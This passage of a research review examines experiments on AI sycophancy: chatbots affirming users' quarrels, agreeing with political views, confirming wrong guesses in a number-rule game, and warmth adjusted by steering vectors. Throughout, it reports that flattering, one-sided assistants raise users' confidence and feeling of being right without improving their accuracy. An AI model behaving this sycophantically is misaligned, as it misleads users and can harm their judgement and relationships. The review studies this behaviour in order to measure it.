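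In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds of conversation. Cheng and colleagues selected them from 1,713 recruits because they remembered something very similar to one of four ambiguous situations, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to treat each person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

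Affirmation made people feel more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the two experiments with imagined quarrels and by 1.04 points in the one with real quarrels. It reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

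Cheng and colleagues give each difference both in points and as a percentage of the average in the disapproval group, which makes it possible to work out roughly what the averages were:

| | People | Felt in the right after disapproval | Felt in the right after affirmation | Willing to repair after disapproval | Willing to repair after affirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
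| Imagined quarrel, with the reply credited to a human or an AI | 801 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

People who received affirmation rated their own rightness a little above 5 in all three experiments. The effect was smaller in real quarrels because people in them stayed more convinced that they were right after disapproval. They may have had a better case, since the forum had already ruled against the people who posted the imagined quarrels, whereas the real ones were ambiguous by design. Willingness to repair the relationship, by contrast, was about 5 after disapproval in every experiment, and affirmation lowered it less when the relationship was real.

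These results complicate the finding about facts. An assistant asked about a private quarrel has only the user's account, so it can't supply outside facts as a chatbot discussing gun control can. Its affirmation still moved people by one or two points on a seven-point scale. Perhaps people treat an outsider's verdict as evidence of whether they behaved badly, but give it little weight in deciding whether the state should restrict guns. The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may have contributed to the effect.

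Trusting a reply less did little to reduce its influence. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had written the same words. Participants trusted the reply more when they were told it came from a human, but affirmation influenced both groups about equally. It had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective, and participants often described the affirming assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

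### The number-rule game

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction of certainty without progress with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but it is natural to start with a narrower guess, such as "the numbers go up by 2". People stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. An assistant running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, they guessed and rated again, and the assistant showed them one more before their final answer. There were five versions of the assistant:

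| Assistant | How it chose the sequences | People who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | From a prepared list of random even numbers, regardless of the guess | 29.5% |
| Rule disconfirming | Even numbers that broke the guess, such as 2-8-14 for "go up by 2" | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instructions about sequences, but instructions to validate the person's thinking enthusiastically | 11.8% |
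| Rule confirming | Even numbers that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
| Default | No instructions beyond running the game | 5.9% |

Confidence rose by 9.5 points with the rule-confirming assistant and by 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the rule-disconfirming assistant and by 56.8 with random sequences. Among people who never found the rule, the rule-confirming assistant still raised confidence by 10.5 points. It left out the sequences that would have exposed their mistake, although every sequence it showed them did obey the true rule.

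The effect on confidence is much clearer than the effect on discovery. The rule-confirming and rule-disconfirming groups did not differ significantly in how often they found the rule. The default group found it significantly less often than the rule-disconfirming group, but only on a one-sided test. Batista and Griffiths concluded that the default and rule-confirming assistants were statistically equivalent, but for discovery they counted any difference of up to 11.9 percentage points as equivalent. That margin is larger than the 8.2-point gap between the default and rule-disconfirming groups, so the result is weak evidence that the default and rule-confirming assistants affect discovery equally.

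More people also dropped out of the random-sequence group, where 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the rule-confirming group. This difference can't explain the fall in confidence, because even if everyone who dropped out had stayed as confident as they began, the average fall would still have been about 48 points.

The five assistants differ in something other than how much they agree, so ranking them from most to least agreeable would not show the effect of agreement. If someone guesses that the numbers go up by 2, the rule-disconfirming assistant always contradicts her, and the assistant that shows random even numbers almost always does. Both have an agreement rate near zero, yet one lowered confidence by nearly three times as much as the other and led twice as many people to the rule.

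A likely reason is that the random assistant's sequences often ruled out more hypotheses than those from the assistant designed to prove people wrong. The sequence 2-8-14 disproves "go up by 2" but not "go up by equal steps" or "go up", whereas 48-6-20 disproves all three. Three different even numbers in random order are ascending only one time in six, so the chance that two such sequences are both consistent with "go up" is about 3%.

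The agreeable assistant also doesn't fit the ordering, but for a different reason: its instructions concerned praise, not evidence. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the default assistant, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of about 100. Placing either assistant on a scale of agreement would require counting how often the sequences it chose happened to fit the user's guess.

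### How much of each effect comes from agreement

Two of the three studies provide a baseline, which is needed to tell how much of the gap between an agreeing and an opposing assistant is due to each.

| Experiment and measure | Gap between the agreeing and opposing assistants | Part due to agreement | Part due to opposition | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political chats, extremity | 4.96 points | 2.68 | 2.28 | Chat about pets |
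| Number rule, confidence | 30.1 points | 9.5 | 20.6 | The person's first rating |
| Real quarrels, feeling in the right | 1.04 points | Unknown | Unknown | None |

Agreement accounts for just over half of the gap in the political chats and about a third of the gap between the rule-confirming and rule-disconfirming assistants. In the real quarrels it could account for nearly all of the gap or hardly any, because Cheng and colleagues took ratings only after the conversation and every participant talked to one of the two assistants. If people would have rated themselves at 5 without any conversation, affirmation added about 0.2 points and disapproval removed 0.8. If they would have rated themselves at 4.2, affirmation produced the whole gap. Most people probably start out thinking they were more right than wrong in their own quarrels, which would favour a substantial role for disapproval, but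 this is a guess.

The disapproving assistant was also biased. In the imagined quarrels, its verdict at least matched the forum's, but in the real ones it was told to find fault with whatever the person had done, and some of those people had presumably behaved well. The 1.04-point gap is therefore the difference between a sycophantic assistant and one that always finds fault, not an estimate of what would happen if a developer removed sycophancy from a product.

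Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral assistant because people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Users can also miss disagreement. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants said after a political conversation whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. Most answered correctly, but they were less accurate about chatbots that disagreed, particularly ones on their own political side. This was probably because the chatbots were so respectful that participants did not recognize their objections. The experiment's results held among participants who had identified the chatbot's stance correctly.

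So people may experience an assistant as more agreeable than a researcher scores it, and the level of agreement that feels neutral may be some way below 50%. A neutral assistant is still worth including, but this is a reason to check how neutral it is. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes doing this by measuring how often sycophantic behaviours appeared in each assistant's replies and by asking participants how the assistant had come across.

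The pets conversation avoids this problem by leaving out gun control, but its participants also miss the information about gun control that the sycophantic chatbot gave while agreeing. If balanced facts moderate people's views, the effect of agreement would be larger than 2.68 points when measured against a chatbot that gave both sides equally.

The person's own first rating is also an imperfect baseline, because people might grow more confident in a guess simply by repeating it three times. A group that saw only 2-4-6 would show how much of the 9.5-point rise came from the confirming sequences.

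The right comparison depends on its purpose. Someone deciding whether to ask an assistant about a quarrel needs to compare asking it with what they would do otherwise, such as asking a friend or nobody. A developer deciding how agreeable to make the assistant knows that people will use it, so they need to compare the current version with its proposed replacement.

### Why the results fit several curves

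All three studies assigned people to assistants at random, so the differences between groups are very likely effects of the assistants rather than of who chose to use them. The political chats are the most informative about how the effect varies with the amount of agreement, because they included an unprompted chatbot as well as a sycophantic and a disagreeable one. The disagreeable chatbot made people's views less extreme, the unprompted one made no significant difference, and the sycophantic one made them more extreme. These results are equally consistent with a straight line and with a threshold somewhere above the ordinary level of agreement.

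If the disagreeable chatbot had a supporting share of 10% and the sycophantic one 90%, a straight line between their effects would rise by 0.062 points for each extra percentage point of support. If the unprompted chatbot had a supporting share of 50%, the line would predict an increase of 0.2 points, which would be very hard to detect in an experiment whose largest effect on extremity was 2.68. If its share was 80%, the line would predict an increase of about 2.1 points, nearly as large as the sycophantic chatbot's. Finding no effect in that case would suggest that the curve stays flat and then climbs. The shape that the null result supports therefore depends on the unprompted chatbot's supporting share, which cannot be determined from the instructions given to the chatbots.

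Comparing experiments that used different amounts of agreement doesn't show the effect of the amount either. In the work of Cheng and colleagues, a single affirming reply about an imagined quarrel had a larger effect than eight rounds of affirmation about a real one. But people were judging a stranger's conduct in the imagined quarrels and their own in the real ones, so these results don't show that agreement works less well as it accumulates.

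Results for unmodified assistants are just as hard to combine. One assistant had no significant effect on the extremity of political opinions, another raised confidence in a guess about numbers by 5.4 points, and the one that Conlon and Schwardmann tested moved people's choices away from their initial leanings. The experiments used different tasks and measured different kinds of belief change, so the results could reflect a single relationship between agreement and belief or a different one in each experiment.

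## Experiments with several levels of agreement in one study

Two experiments from 2026 compared several assistants and measured how far each one sided with users. Conlon and Schwardmann counted the arguments on each side in participants' actual conversations. Naveed and Fain scored four assistants on published tests and then let people talk to them. Measuring agreement makes it possible to examine how much beliefs change as agreement increases and where that trend reverses, though neither experiment has enough levels to establish the full pattern.

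### Thirty decisions

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 American adults each make ten decisions drawn at random from a set of thirty. Seven of the thirty had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill from a table of rates. The others depended on taste, values or guesswork. For example, people divided $3 between themselves and a stranger, split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, or rated a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Most of the decisions could affect a real payment.

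Before each decision, people clicked one of two buttons to show which way they were leaning. In the game with the stranger, the buttons were labeled "Send little or nothing" and "Send a substantial amount". They then either went straight to the decision, talked for about three minutes to a baseline chatbot, or talked to a more sycophantic one. The order was random, and everyone went through each condition at least three times. The more sycophantic chatbot had the same instructions as the baseline one, plus a sentence telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

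That sentence increased the share of supporting arguments from 61.9% to 77.3%, or from roughly eight for and five against to seven for and two against. To measure this share, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations and had a language model mark which ones the chatbot raised. They also had research assistants rate 160 of the conversations. The model agreed with a human rater on 79% of the considerations, while the human raters agreed with one another on 73%.

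The outcome was the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions. Conlon and Schwardmann estimated it with the regression

*Choice* = *α* + *β*₀ *LeanUp* + *β*₁ *T* *LeanUp* + *β*₂ *T* *LeanDown* + *ε*.

*Choice* is the final decision, measured in standard deviations of the choices people made on that task without a chat. *LeanUp* is 1 for people who leaned towards the higher option and 0 for everyone else, and *LeanDown* is the same for the lower option. *T* is 1 after a chat and 0 without one. *β*₀ is the gap between the two groups without a chat, *β*₁ is how far a chat moved the people who leaned up, and *β*₂ is how far it moved the people who leaned down. The change in the gap is *β*₁ − *β*₂, which is negative if the chat brought the groups closer together.

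Without a chat, the choices of people who leaned up and people who leaned down ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. The baseline chatbot lowered the first group's choices by 0.113 and raised the second group's by 0.103, which closed the gap by 0.216 (95% CI 0.147 to 0.285), or about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot moved the groups' choices in the same directions by only 0.012 and 0.021, which closed the gap by 0.033 (95% CI −0.038 to 0.104). The difference between the two chatbots is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

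So extra agreement affected people's choices by preventing the conversation from bringing those choices closer together. Neither chatbot drove choices further apart than having no chat.

The paper's main text wrongly gives 1.79 standard deviations as the amount by which the baseline chatbot narrowed the gap in the first five tasks. That is more than the whole gap, so the two groups would have had to swap places. The appendix table gives 0.179, compared with 0.236 in the last five tasks. This difference could easily be chance, so people do not seem to have reacted differently to the baseline chatbot once they had a flattering one to compare it with.

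### Where the line crosses zero

Between the two chatbots, the supporting share rose by 15.4 percentage points and the change in the gap rose by 0.183 standard deviations, or 0.012 per point. At that rate, another 2.8 points would eliminate the remaining convergence of 0.033 standard deviations. A straight line through the two averages therefore crosses zero at a supporting share of about 80%, where a chat would leave people as far apart as no chat. This share is a threshold only in that the effect changes direction there, because on a straight line every extra point of agreement weakens convergence by the same amount.

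The 80% figure is an extrapolation, since neither chatbot averaged that much support. The true crossing could also be lower, because the confidence interval at 77.3% includes zero. A rough calculation from the published standard errors, allowing for the comparison group that both estimates share, puts the crossing between 75% and 89%, assuming the line is straight. Extending the line the other way implies that an assistant giving equal numbers of arguments on both sides would narrow the gap by 0.36 standard deviations, or about a third, but the experiment did not test such an assistant.

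The crossing also depends on which outcome is on the vertical axis:

| Outcome, compared with no chat | Baseline chatbot (61.9%) | More sycophantic chatbot (77.3%) | Where a straight line crosses zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in choices | −0.216 | −0.033 | 80% |
| Gap in choices, leaving out the carbon-offset task | −0.237 | −0.043 | 81% |
| Gap in choices, with certainty ratings for the three tasks with only two options | −0.141 | −0.008 | 78% |
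| Gap in confidence | −0.072 | +0.120 | 68% |

The middle two rows are checks. In the carbon-offset task, Conlon and Schwardmann had mislabelled the buttons, so people who valued the offset less appeared to need more money to give it up. In the tasks with only two options, someone who already favours one option cannot move further towards it, so even random changes of mind look like convergence. Replacing those choices with ratings of certainty shrinks the baseline effect by a third but barely moves the crossing.

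The last row is more important. After most decisions, people also said how sure they were that the right choice lay above a set point, such as sending the stranger more than $1.50. The baseline chatbot brought the two groups slightly closer on this measure, but the more sycophantic one moved them further apart. The effect changes direction at a supporting share of 68%, which lies between the two measured doses, so this estimate requires no extrapolation. The divergence appears only in the appendix, while the main text discusses confidence in people's initial leanings only for the baseline chatbot. At a supporting share of 77%, people chose much as they would have without a chat, but they were more convinced that their own side was right.

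A single crossing for both underlying models may also be misleading. Each chatbot ran on GPT-4o in some conversations and on GPT-5.2 in others, again at random. After controls for task and person, the extra sentence changed GPT-4o's effect on the gap from −0.178 to −0.094, so even the more sycophantic version narrowed the gap. It changed GPT-5.2's effect from −0.240 to +0.030. Perhaps GPT-5.2 followed the instruction more closely and agreed with users more, or perhaps its one-sided arguments were more persuasive. Measuring the supporting share separately for each model's full conversations would help distinguish these explanations.

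### Whether the line is straight

Two averages can't show whether the relationship is linear, but Conlon and Schwardmann also compared tasks, because chatbots took the user's side more on some than on others. They plotted sixty points, one for each task with each chatbot, and found that the change in the gap rose by 0.011 standard deviations for each percentage point of supporting share. This is close to the 0.012 from the two averages but doesn't independently confirm it, since the sixty points include the difference between the chatbots.

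Counting arguments in full conversations can mislead, because someone determined to keep her $3 may draw more supporting arguments out of a chatbot, and she would have kept the money anyway. To avoid this problem, Conlon and Schwardmann also scored the chatbots' first replies alone, using a standard opening message for each task and leaning. The slope was then 0.007, smaller but still clearly above zero. Even this comparison could mislead, because tasks on which chatbots give one-sided advice may differ from the rest in other ways.

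The best evidence on curvature comes from looking at individual conversations with each chatbot separately. If agreement did nothing until the supporting share reached, say, 70%, the slope should be much shallower among baseline conversations, more of which fall below that level. If the effect were levelling off, it should be shallower among the more sycophantic ones. In fact the slopes were almost the same:

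| Widening of the gap per percentage point of supporting share | Baseline conversations | More sycophantic conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.0095 | 0.0092 |
| Controls for task, leaning and person | 0.0124 | 0.0105 |

The small drop in the second row is well within the margin of error, so a straight line is the simplest description of the range this experiment covered. But these slopes have the same weakness as the full-conversation scores, because people with firm views may both draw more support from the assistant and make more extreme choices. If that bias is strong enough, it could make a curved relationship look straight.

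Only the comparison between the two chatbots used random assignment, and the chatbots differed in more than their supporting shares. The more sycophantic one also stated fewer facts, was correct less often on tasks with a right answer, and flattered people more. Some of the 0.012 per point may therefore come from the loss of information rather than from more agreement. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to keep the number of facts constant while changing which side they favoured.

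### What experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked how a chatbot resembling ChatGPT would change the gap if it turned out to be sycophantic. Most (82.3%) predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap, and only 10.0% predicted that it would narrow the gap by at least as much as it did. The actual effect used for this comparison was −0.134, because the survey asked about certainty, not choices, on the tasks with two options. The 110 experts who went on to forecast individual tasks expected the gap to widen by 0.08 standard deviations on average.

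Most experts expected an ordinary chatbot to drive people apart, but it brought them closer together, which puts the crossing point above an ordinary chatbot's level of agreement. Of the few experts who predicted convergence, nearly three quarters wrongly expected a more flattering chatbot to bring people even closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that the survey may have exaggerated the experts' error because it drew attention to sycophancy before asking for a forecast.

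### Why a slanted adviser brought people together

The most likely reason is that the chatbot told people things they didn't know. In baseline conversations, the gap was 0.09 standard deviations narrower for each extra checkable fact the chatbot stated. On tasks with a correct answer, it was 0.60 standard deviations narrower if the chatbot mentioned a number close to that answer. These facts and numbers move both groups towards the same view, whatever they were leaning towards.

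As expected, the gap was wider in conversations where a larger share of the arguments were supporting. The main text mistakenly reports less convergence where the chatbot gave more opposing arguments; the coefficient in the appendix is for the share of supporting arguments. Each additional supporting argument was associated with a gap 0.32 standard deviations wider, and each additional opposing argument with a gap 0.24 standard deviations narrower. These results count against the idea that people converged because opposing arguments were new to them and so influenced them more.

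Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether praise makes criticism easier to accept. They found no evidence that it does, since opposing arguments did not narrow the gap more when they came with more supporting ones. Longer conversations might have produced more convergence if people had simply used the time to think again. They did not, but this is a weak test because nearly all the conversations lasted between two and a half and four minutes.

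Of the three measures of sycophancy, the supporting share predicted the gap best, followed by ratings of how much the chatbot agreed, and then flattery. This fits the finding from the political chats that validation without facts had no detectable effect on extremity. But these patterns are all correlations within conversations, and they don't explain why arguments slanted eight to five in the user's favour didn't push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect the slant and subtract it, as in the model described earlier. Another is that the slant was too small to outweigh the shared information.

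### Four assistants and three policy questions

Naveed and Fain covered a wider range of agreement with far fewer people. They used GPT-5.4-mini without any special instructions as their baseline and wrote instructions for three other versions:

- The objective assistant was to put accuracy before agreement, point out errors directly, and hold its position unless the user offered a real reason to change it.
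- The soft-sycophantic assistant was to start with what was reasonable in the user's view and raise any concerns gently.
- The hard-sycophantic assistant was to agree even when it had doubts and never tell users that they were wrong.

On two-option questions about language-processing research, the objective assistant matched the user's stated view 54.8% of the time, the baseline 71.7% and the hard-sycophantic assistant 89.5%. The assistants thus ranged from nearly neutral to agreeing nearly all the time.

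Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to one assistant each. Everyone discussed three statements: that social media companies should have stronger content moderation, that a four-day working week should become standard, and that governments should ban single-use plastics. The discussions were short, at 3.4 exchanges on average. Before and after each one, people rated their agreement with the statement and their confidence on five-point scales. The results cover 597 discussions:

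| Share of discussions in which | Objective | Baseline | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opinion rating changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| The opinion moved away from neutral | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| Confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

The first row combines movements in opposite directions, which hides the difference the assistant made. When people changed their rating, they moved away from neutral 53% of the time after talking to the objective assistant and three quarters of the time after talking to the baseline assistant.

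Confidence rose by 0.38 points on average across the whole study, and the average change did not differ significantly between assistants. Confidence fell more often with the objective assistant than with the baseline, and the adjusted odds of a fall were about five times as high (95% interval 1.9 to 13.6). But the overall test for differences among the four assistants was just short of significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested (p = 0.056).

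### Saturation or noise

In the second row of the table, the figure rises from 19% with the objective assistant to 28% with the baseline assistant, then stops rising. Taken at face value, this means that an ordinary assistant already agrees enough to have the full effect, and making it more sycophantic would add nothing.

The samples are too small to support that reading. If the four groups were about equal in size, each percentage comes from roughly 150 discussions and has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points. The 9-point rise from objective to baseline has a 95% interval of about 0 to 19 points. The 2-point drop from baseline to hard-sycophantic has an interval of about −12 to +8, so the true change could be a rise almost as large as the first. These intervals should be somewhat wider because each person contributed three discussions.

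Other curves fit equally well. With agreement on the language-research questions as the horizontal axis, the best straight line through the objective, baseline and hard-sycophantic assistants passes through 21%, 25% and 28%, all within 4 points of the observed figures. Even a flat line at 25%, which would mean that agreement has no effect, stays within the margins of error. Naveed and Fain would have needed about 1,500 discussions with each assistant, ten times as many as they had, for the usual 80% chance of detecting a second step half the size of the first.

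People's ratings of the assistants show a much clearer plateau. On a five-point scale of respectfulness, they rated the objective assistant 0.78 points below the baseline, 0.71 below the soft-sycophantic one and 0.81 below the hard-sycophantic one, each give or take about a quarter of a point. The other three did not differ significantly from one another. However, these ratings reflect the assistants' manner, and people can enjoy two assistants equally while one changes their minds more. The hard-sycophantic assistant also averaged 4.47 out of 5, which leaves little room for a higher rating.

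Loss of confidence follows a different pattern, falling from 14% to 4% and then rising to 10%. If that pattern is real, the most agreeable assistant made some people doubt themselves, perhaps because they noticed the flattery and stopped finding it reassuring. But the rise from 4% to 10% would be only just significant if it were the only comparison, and it is one of six possible comparisons among the four assistants. A larger experiment would be worth running to test it.

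### Which distance to put on the axis

Saturation also depends on how far apart the assistants are, and different tests give very different answers. Naveed and Fain ran several:

| Share of cases in which the assistant | Objective | Baseline | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated the user | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
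| Took the side of both parties to the same quarrel | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Had a wrong answer after repeated pressure | 18% | 40% | 55% | 91% |

The baseline assistant is 64% of the way from objective to hard-sycophantic when measured by validation, but only 12% when measured by willingness to side with both parties to a quarrel. Suppose the 9-point step from objective to baseline is real and nothing changes after it. If validation is what affects people, most of the increase in validation had already occurred by the baseline. The soft- and hard-sycophantic assistants validated users equally, so a flat result between those two would not be evidence about saturation. If siding with both parties is what affects people, the whole effect appeared in the first eighth of the range, which means it saturates very early.

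None of these tests measured how much the assistants agreed with the 200 people about plastics or the working week. The soft- and hard-sycophantic assistants agreed less with political statements than with any other kind, so 89.5% may overstate how often the hard-sycophantic one agreed with people on policy questions.

The difference between the objective and baseline assistants may not come from the objective assistant's lower rate of agreement, either. The objective assistant was also instructed to push back directly, look for flawed assumptions and skip unnecessary praise, so people may have responded to being challenged or to a cooler tone. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions did not separate agreement from style. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* is better designed to separate them because its assistants shared the same instructions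 on tone.

### Other studies with three conditions

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found a similar step in a smaller study, in which 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that opposed their view, gave a balanced account or reinforced their view. Opinions changed for 59% of people with the opposing chatbot, 31% with the balanced one and 33% with the reinforcing one. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant.

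As in Naveed and Fain's study, the change comes at the low end of the agreement scale, with no apparent change above it. But each group had fewer than 30 people, so the true difference between the balanced and reinforcing chatbots could be more than 20 points in either direction. Counting changes of opinion is also a poor way to detect the effects of agreement, because a chatbot that reinforces someone's opinion gives her no reason to change it, and the count would miss it if she came to hold that opinion more firmly.

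Some experiments, such as Batista and Griffiths's number-rule game, have several conditions but don't arrange them by increasing agreement. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues had people talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The assistant maintained that it had gone too far in one condition and not far enough in another, and had no assigned position in a third. The experiment included 616 people, counting a control group who recorded their own views without talking to an assistant.

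The assistant kept its assigned position whatever the user thought, so this design varied what it argued, not how much it agreed with the user. Each position moved users' opinions towards it. Frantzi and colleagues also had a second model classify each conversation as sycophantic or not, and found no association between sycophancy and opinion change. This is weak evidence that sycophancy doesn't matter, because the model classified nearly every conversation as sycophantic, leaving very few others for comparison.

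Their assistant with no assigned position also moved people towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough, and this result is more useful for drawing a curve. It suggests that an unmodified assistant may shift opinions in a particular direction, separately from its tendency to agree. That makes it harder to interpret Naveed and Fain's finding that their objective assistant shifted ratings 0.36 points towards disagreement with the three statements, compared with the baseline. The objective assistant may have raised objections with people who mostly agreed with the statements, or one of the two assistants may have favoured a particular side regardless of what people believed. Results broken down by people's initial opinions would help to show which.

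### Why 62% and 72% are not on one scale

The percentages from the two main studies (62% and 72% for ordinary assistants, 77% and 90% for sycophantic ones) can't be combined into one curve, because Conlon and Schwardmann report supporting shares while Naveed and Fain report agreement rates. An assistant that picked the user's option every time, but gave three reasons for it and two against, would have an agreement rate of 100% and a supporting share of 60%. The crossing at 80% in one study therefore doesn't show whether the hard-sycophantic assistant in the other, at 89.5%, is above or below the point where choices begin to diverge.

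The comparison groups differ too. Conlon and Schwardmann compared each chatbot with no chat, while Naveed and Fain compared four assistants only with one another. Naveed and Fain's results therefore can't show whether any of the four left people further apart than they would have been without an assistant.

Both studies compared an ordinary assistant with a more sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann found a clear effect and Naveed and Fain found none, but the difference in sample size is enough to explain this apparent conflict. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the extra sycophancy moved each group by only about 0.09 standard deviations in the direction it already leaned. Detecting a shift of that size takes roughly 1,900 decisions with each assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann had about 5,000, while Naveed and Fain had about 150 discussions.

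The studies also leave different parts of the range untested. Conlon and Schwardmann tested nothing more neutral than an ordinary chatbot, but the only visible step in opinions in Naveed and Fain's study occurs in that more neutral range. Conlon and Schwardmann have 60 standard opening messages, two for each task, which they had already sent to 102 commercial models. Putting both studies on one scale would take only 240 short replies, one to each message from each of Naveed and Fain's four assistants. The share of supportive replies would show how close the objective assistant comes to 50% and whether the hard-sycophantic one exceeds 80%.

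## Experiments that run for weeks or adjust the assistant in small steps

In the experiments by Conlon and Schwardmann and by Naveed and Fain, people had a few short conversations in one session. Someone who uses an assistant every day may react differently once the novelty has worn off. Two longer trials followed people for three or four weeks. One varied an assistant's warmth in five steps, and the other compared three assistants that differed in how much they agreed with users.

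### Five strengths of warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector to control a model's "relationship-seeking", or how strongly it behaved as if it wanted to befriend the user. This behaviour includes joking, displaying emotion, claiming to have had personal experiences, and showing a personal interest in the user.

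Kirk and colleagues trained their steering vector instead of using the simplest kind, which is the difference between two averages. They took 15,896 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one, and searched for a vector that made the relationship-seeking reply more likely when added to the activations of Llama-3.1-70B and less likely when subtracted. A multiplier *λ* set the strength and direction of the change. The trials used five values, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unmodified model) to +1 (very warm). When the researchers scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.27.

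A calibration study with 297 people tested whether equal steps in *λ* felt like equal steps in warmth. Perceived relationship-seeking rose with *λ* in a strong linear trend, while the coherence of the replies showed no significant trend. The relationship with *λ* could still be slightly curved, but that would matter little for the main result, which is a peak, because stretching or squeezing the horizontal axis changes how steep a curve looks but can't create or remove a peak.

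Steering also kept the assistant's manner steadier than written instructions did. In simulated conversations, a user asked the assistant halfway through to be less friendly. Claude and GPT-4o, which had written instructions to be warm, dropped by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model moved by less than 0.25. However, Kirk and colleagues ran this test at *λ* = ±1.5, outside the range they used in the trials, and the unsteered model gave way as easily as Claude and GPT-4o. They therefore had the least control over the assistant's manner at the middle of their curve, where the model was unsteered. Experiments that set agreement by instruction may have the same weakness, although probably few participants asked their assistant to change its manner.

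### Liking and attachment peak at moderate warmth

In the main trial, 2,026 British adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

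To describe the effect of warmth, Kirk and colleagues fitted a curve with three terms:

*f*(*λ*) = *b*₁*λ* + *b*₂*λ*² + *b*₃*λ*³.

The linear coefficient *b*₁ is the slope at *λ* = 0, so a positive value means that people like a model slightly warmer than the default more. A negative *b*₂ pulls both ends of the curve down. A negative *b*₃ pulls the warm end down and lifts the cold end. For liking, *b*₁ was positive and the other two were negative. With invented coefficients of 8, −4 and −5, the curve looks like this:

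| *λ* | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking, compared with the unmodified model | −7.0 | −4.4 | 0 | +2.4 | −1.0 |

An experimenter who tested only *λ* = 0 and *λ* = 1 would conclude that warmth slightly reduces liking, while one who tested only −1 and 1 would conclude that it raises liking by 6 points. The main comparison that Kirk and colleagues planned, between the average of the two warm versions and the average of the two cold ones, would show a 6.4-point advantage for warmth but would not show the peak, because the squared term is the same at *λ* and −*λ* and cancels.

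The actual results, in points on scales from 0 to 100, were as follows:

| Outcome | Warm versions minus cold versions | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.4 | Peaks at moderate warmth |
| Engaging | +5.4 | Peaks at moderate warmth |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | No overall advantage for warmth |
| Sad when conversations end | +6.0 | Peaks at moderate warmth |
| Feels understood by the AI | +10.3 | Peaks at moderate warmth |
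| Wants AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Peaks at moderate warmth |
| AI in general seems conscious | +11.0 | Curved |
| AI in general is conscious | +4.9 | Straight line |

The peaks came at *λ* = 0.5, but the nearest other versions tested were at 0 and 1, so the true peaks could be at somewhat lower or higher values of *λ*. Kirk and colleagues suggest that very warm models provoke the same discomfort as robots that look almost human.

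People's behaviour only partly matched their ratings of attachment. At the end of the study, people could leave immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their assistant, and 44% chose the goodbye. The rate was highest for moderately warm models but also high for the coldest one, so warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average. People may have been curious how a very formal assistant would respond to a goodbye.

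### What changed over four weeks

After the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Helpfulness ratings stayed stable, so people were not just getting bored with the questions. A developer who chose between assistants based on first conversations would therefore overestimate how much regular users prefer warmth.

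Attachment changed differently. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warmer ones, but most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Their sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. The effect of a warm assistant depends on both the outcome and the week, so a single curve would hide these differences.

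### The shift in beliefs about AI consciousness

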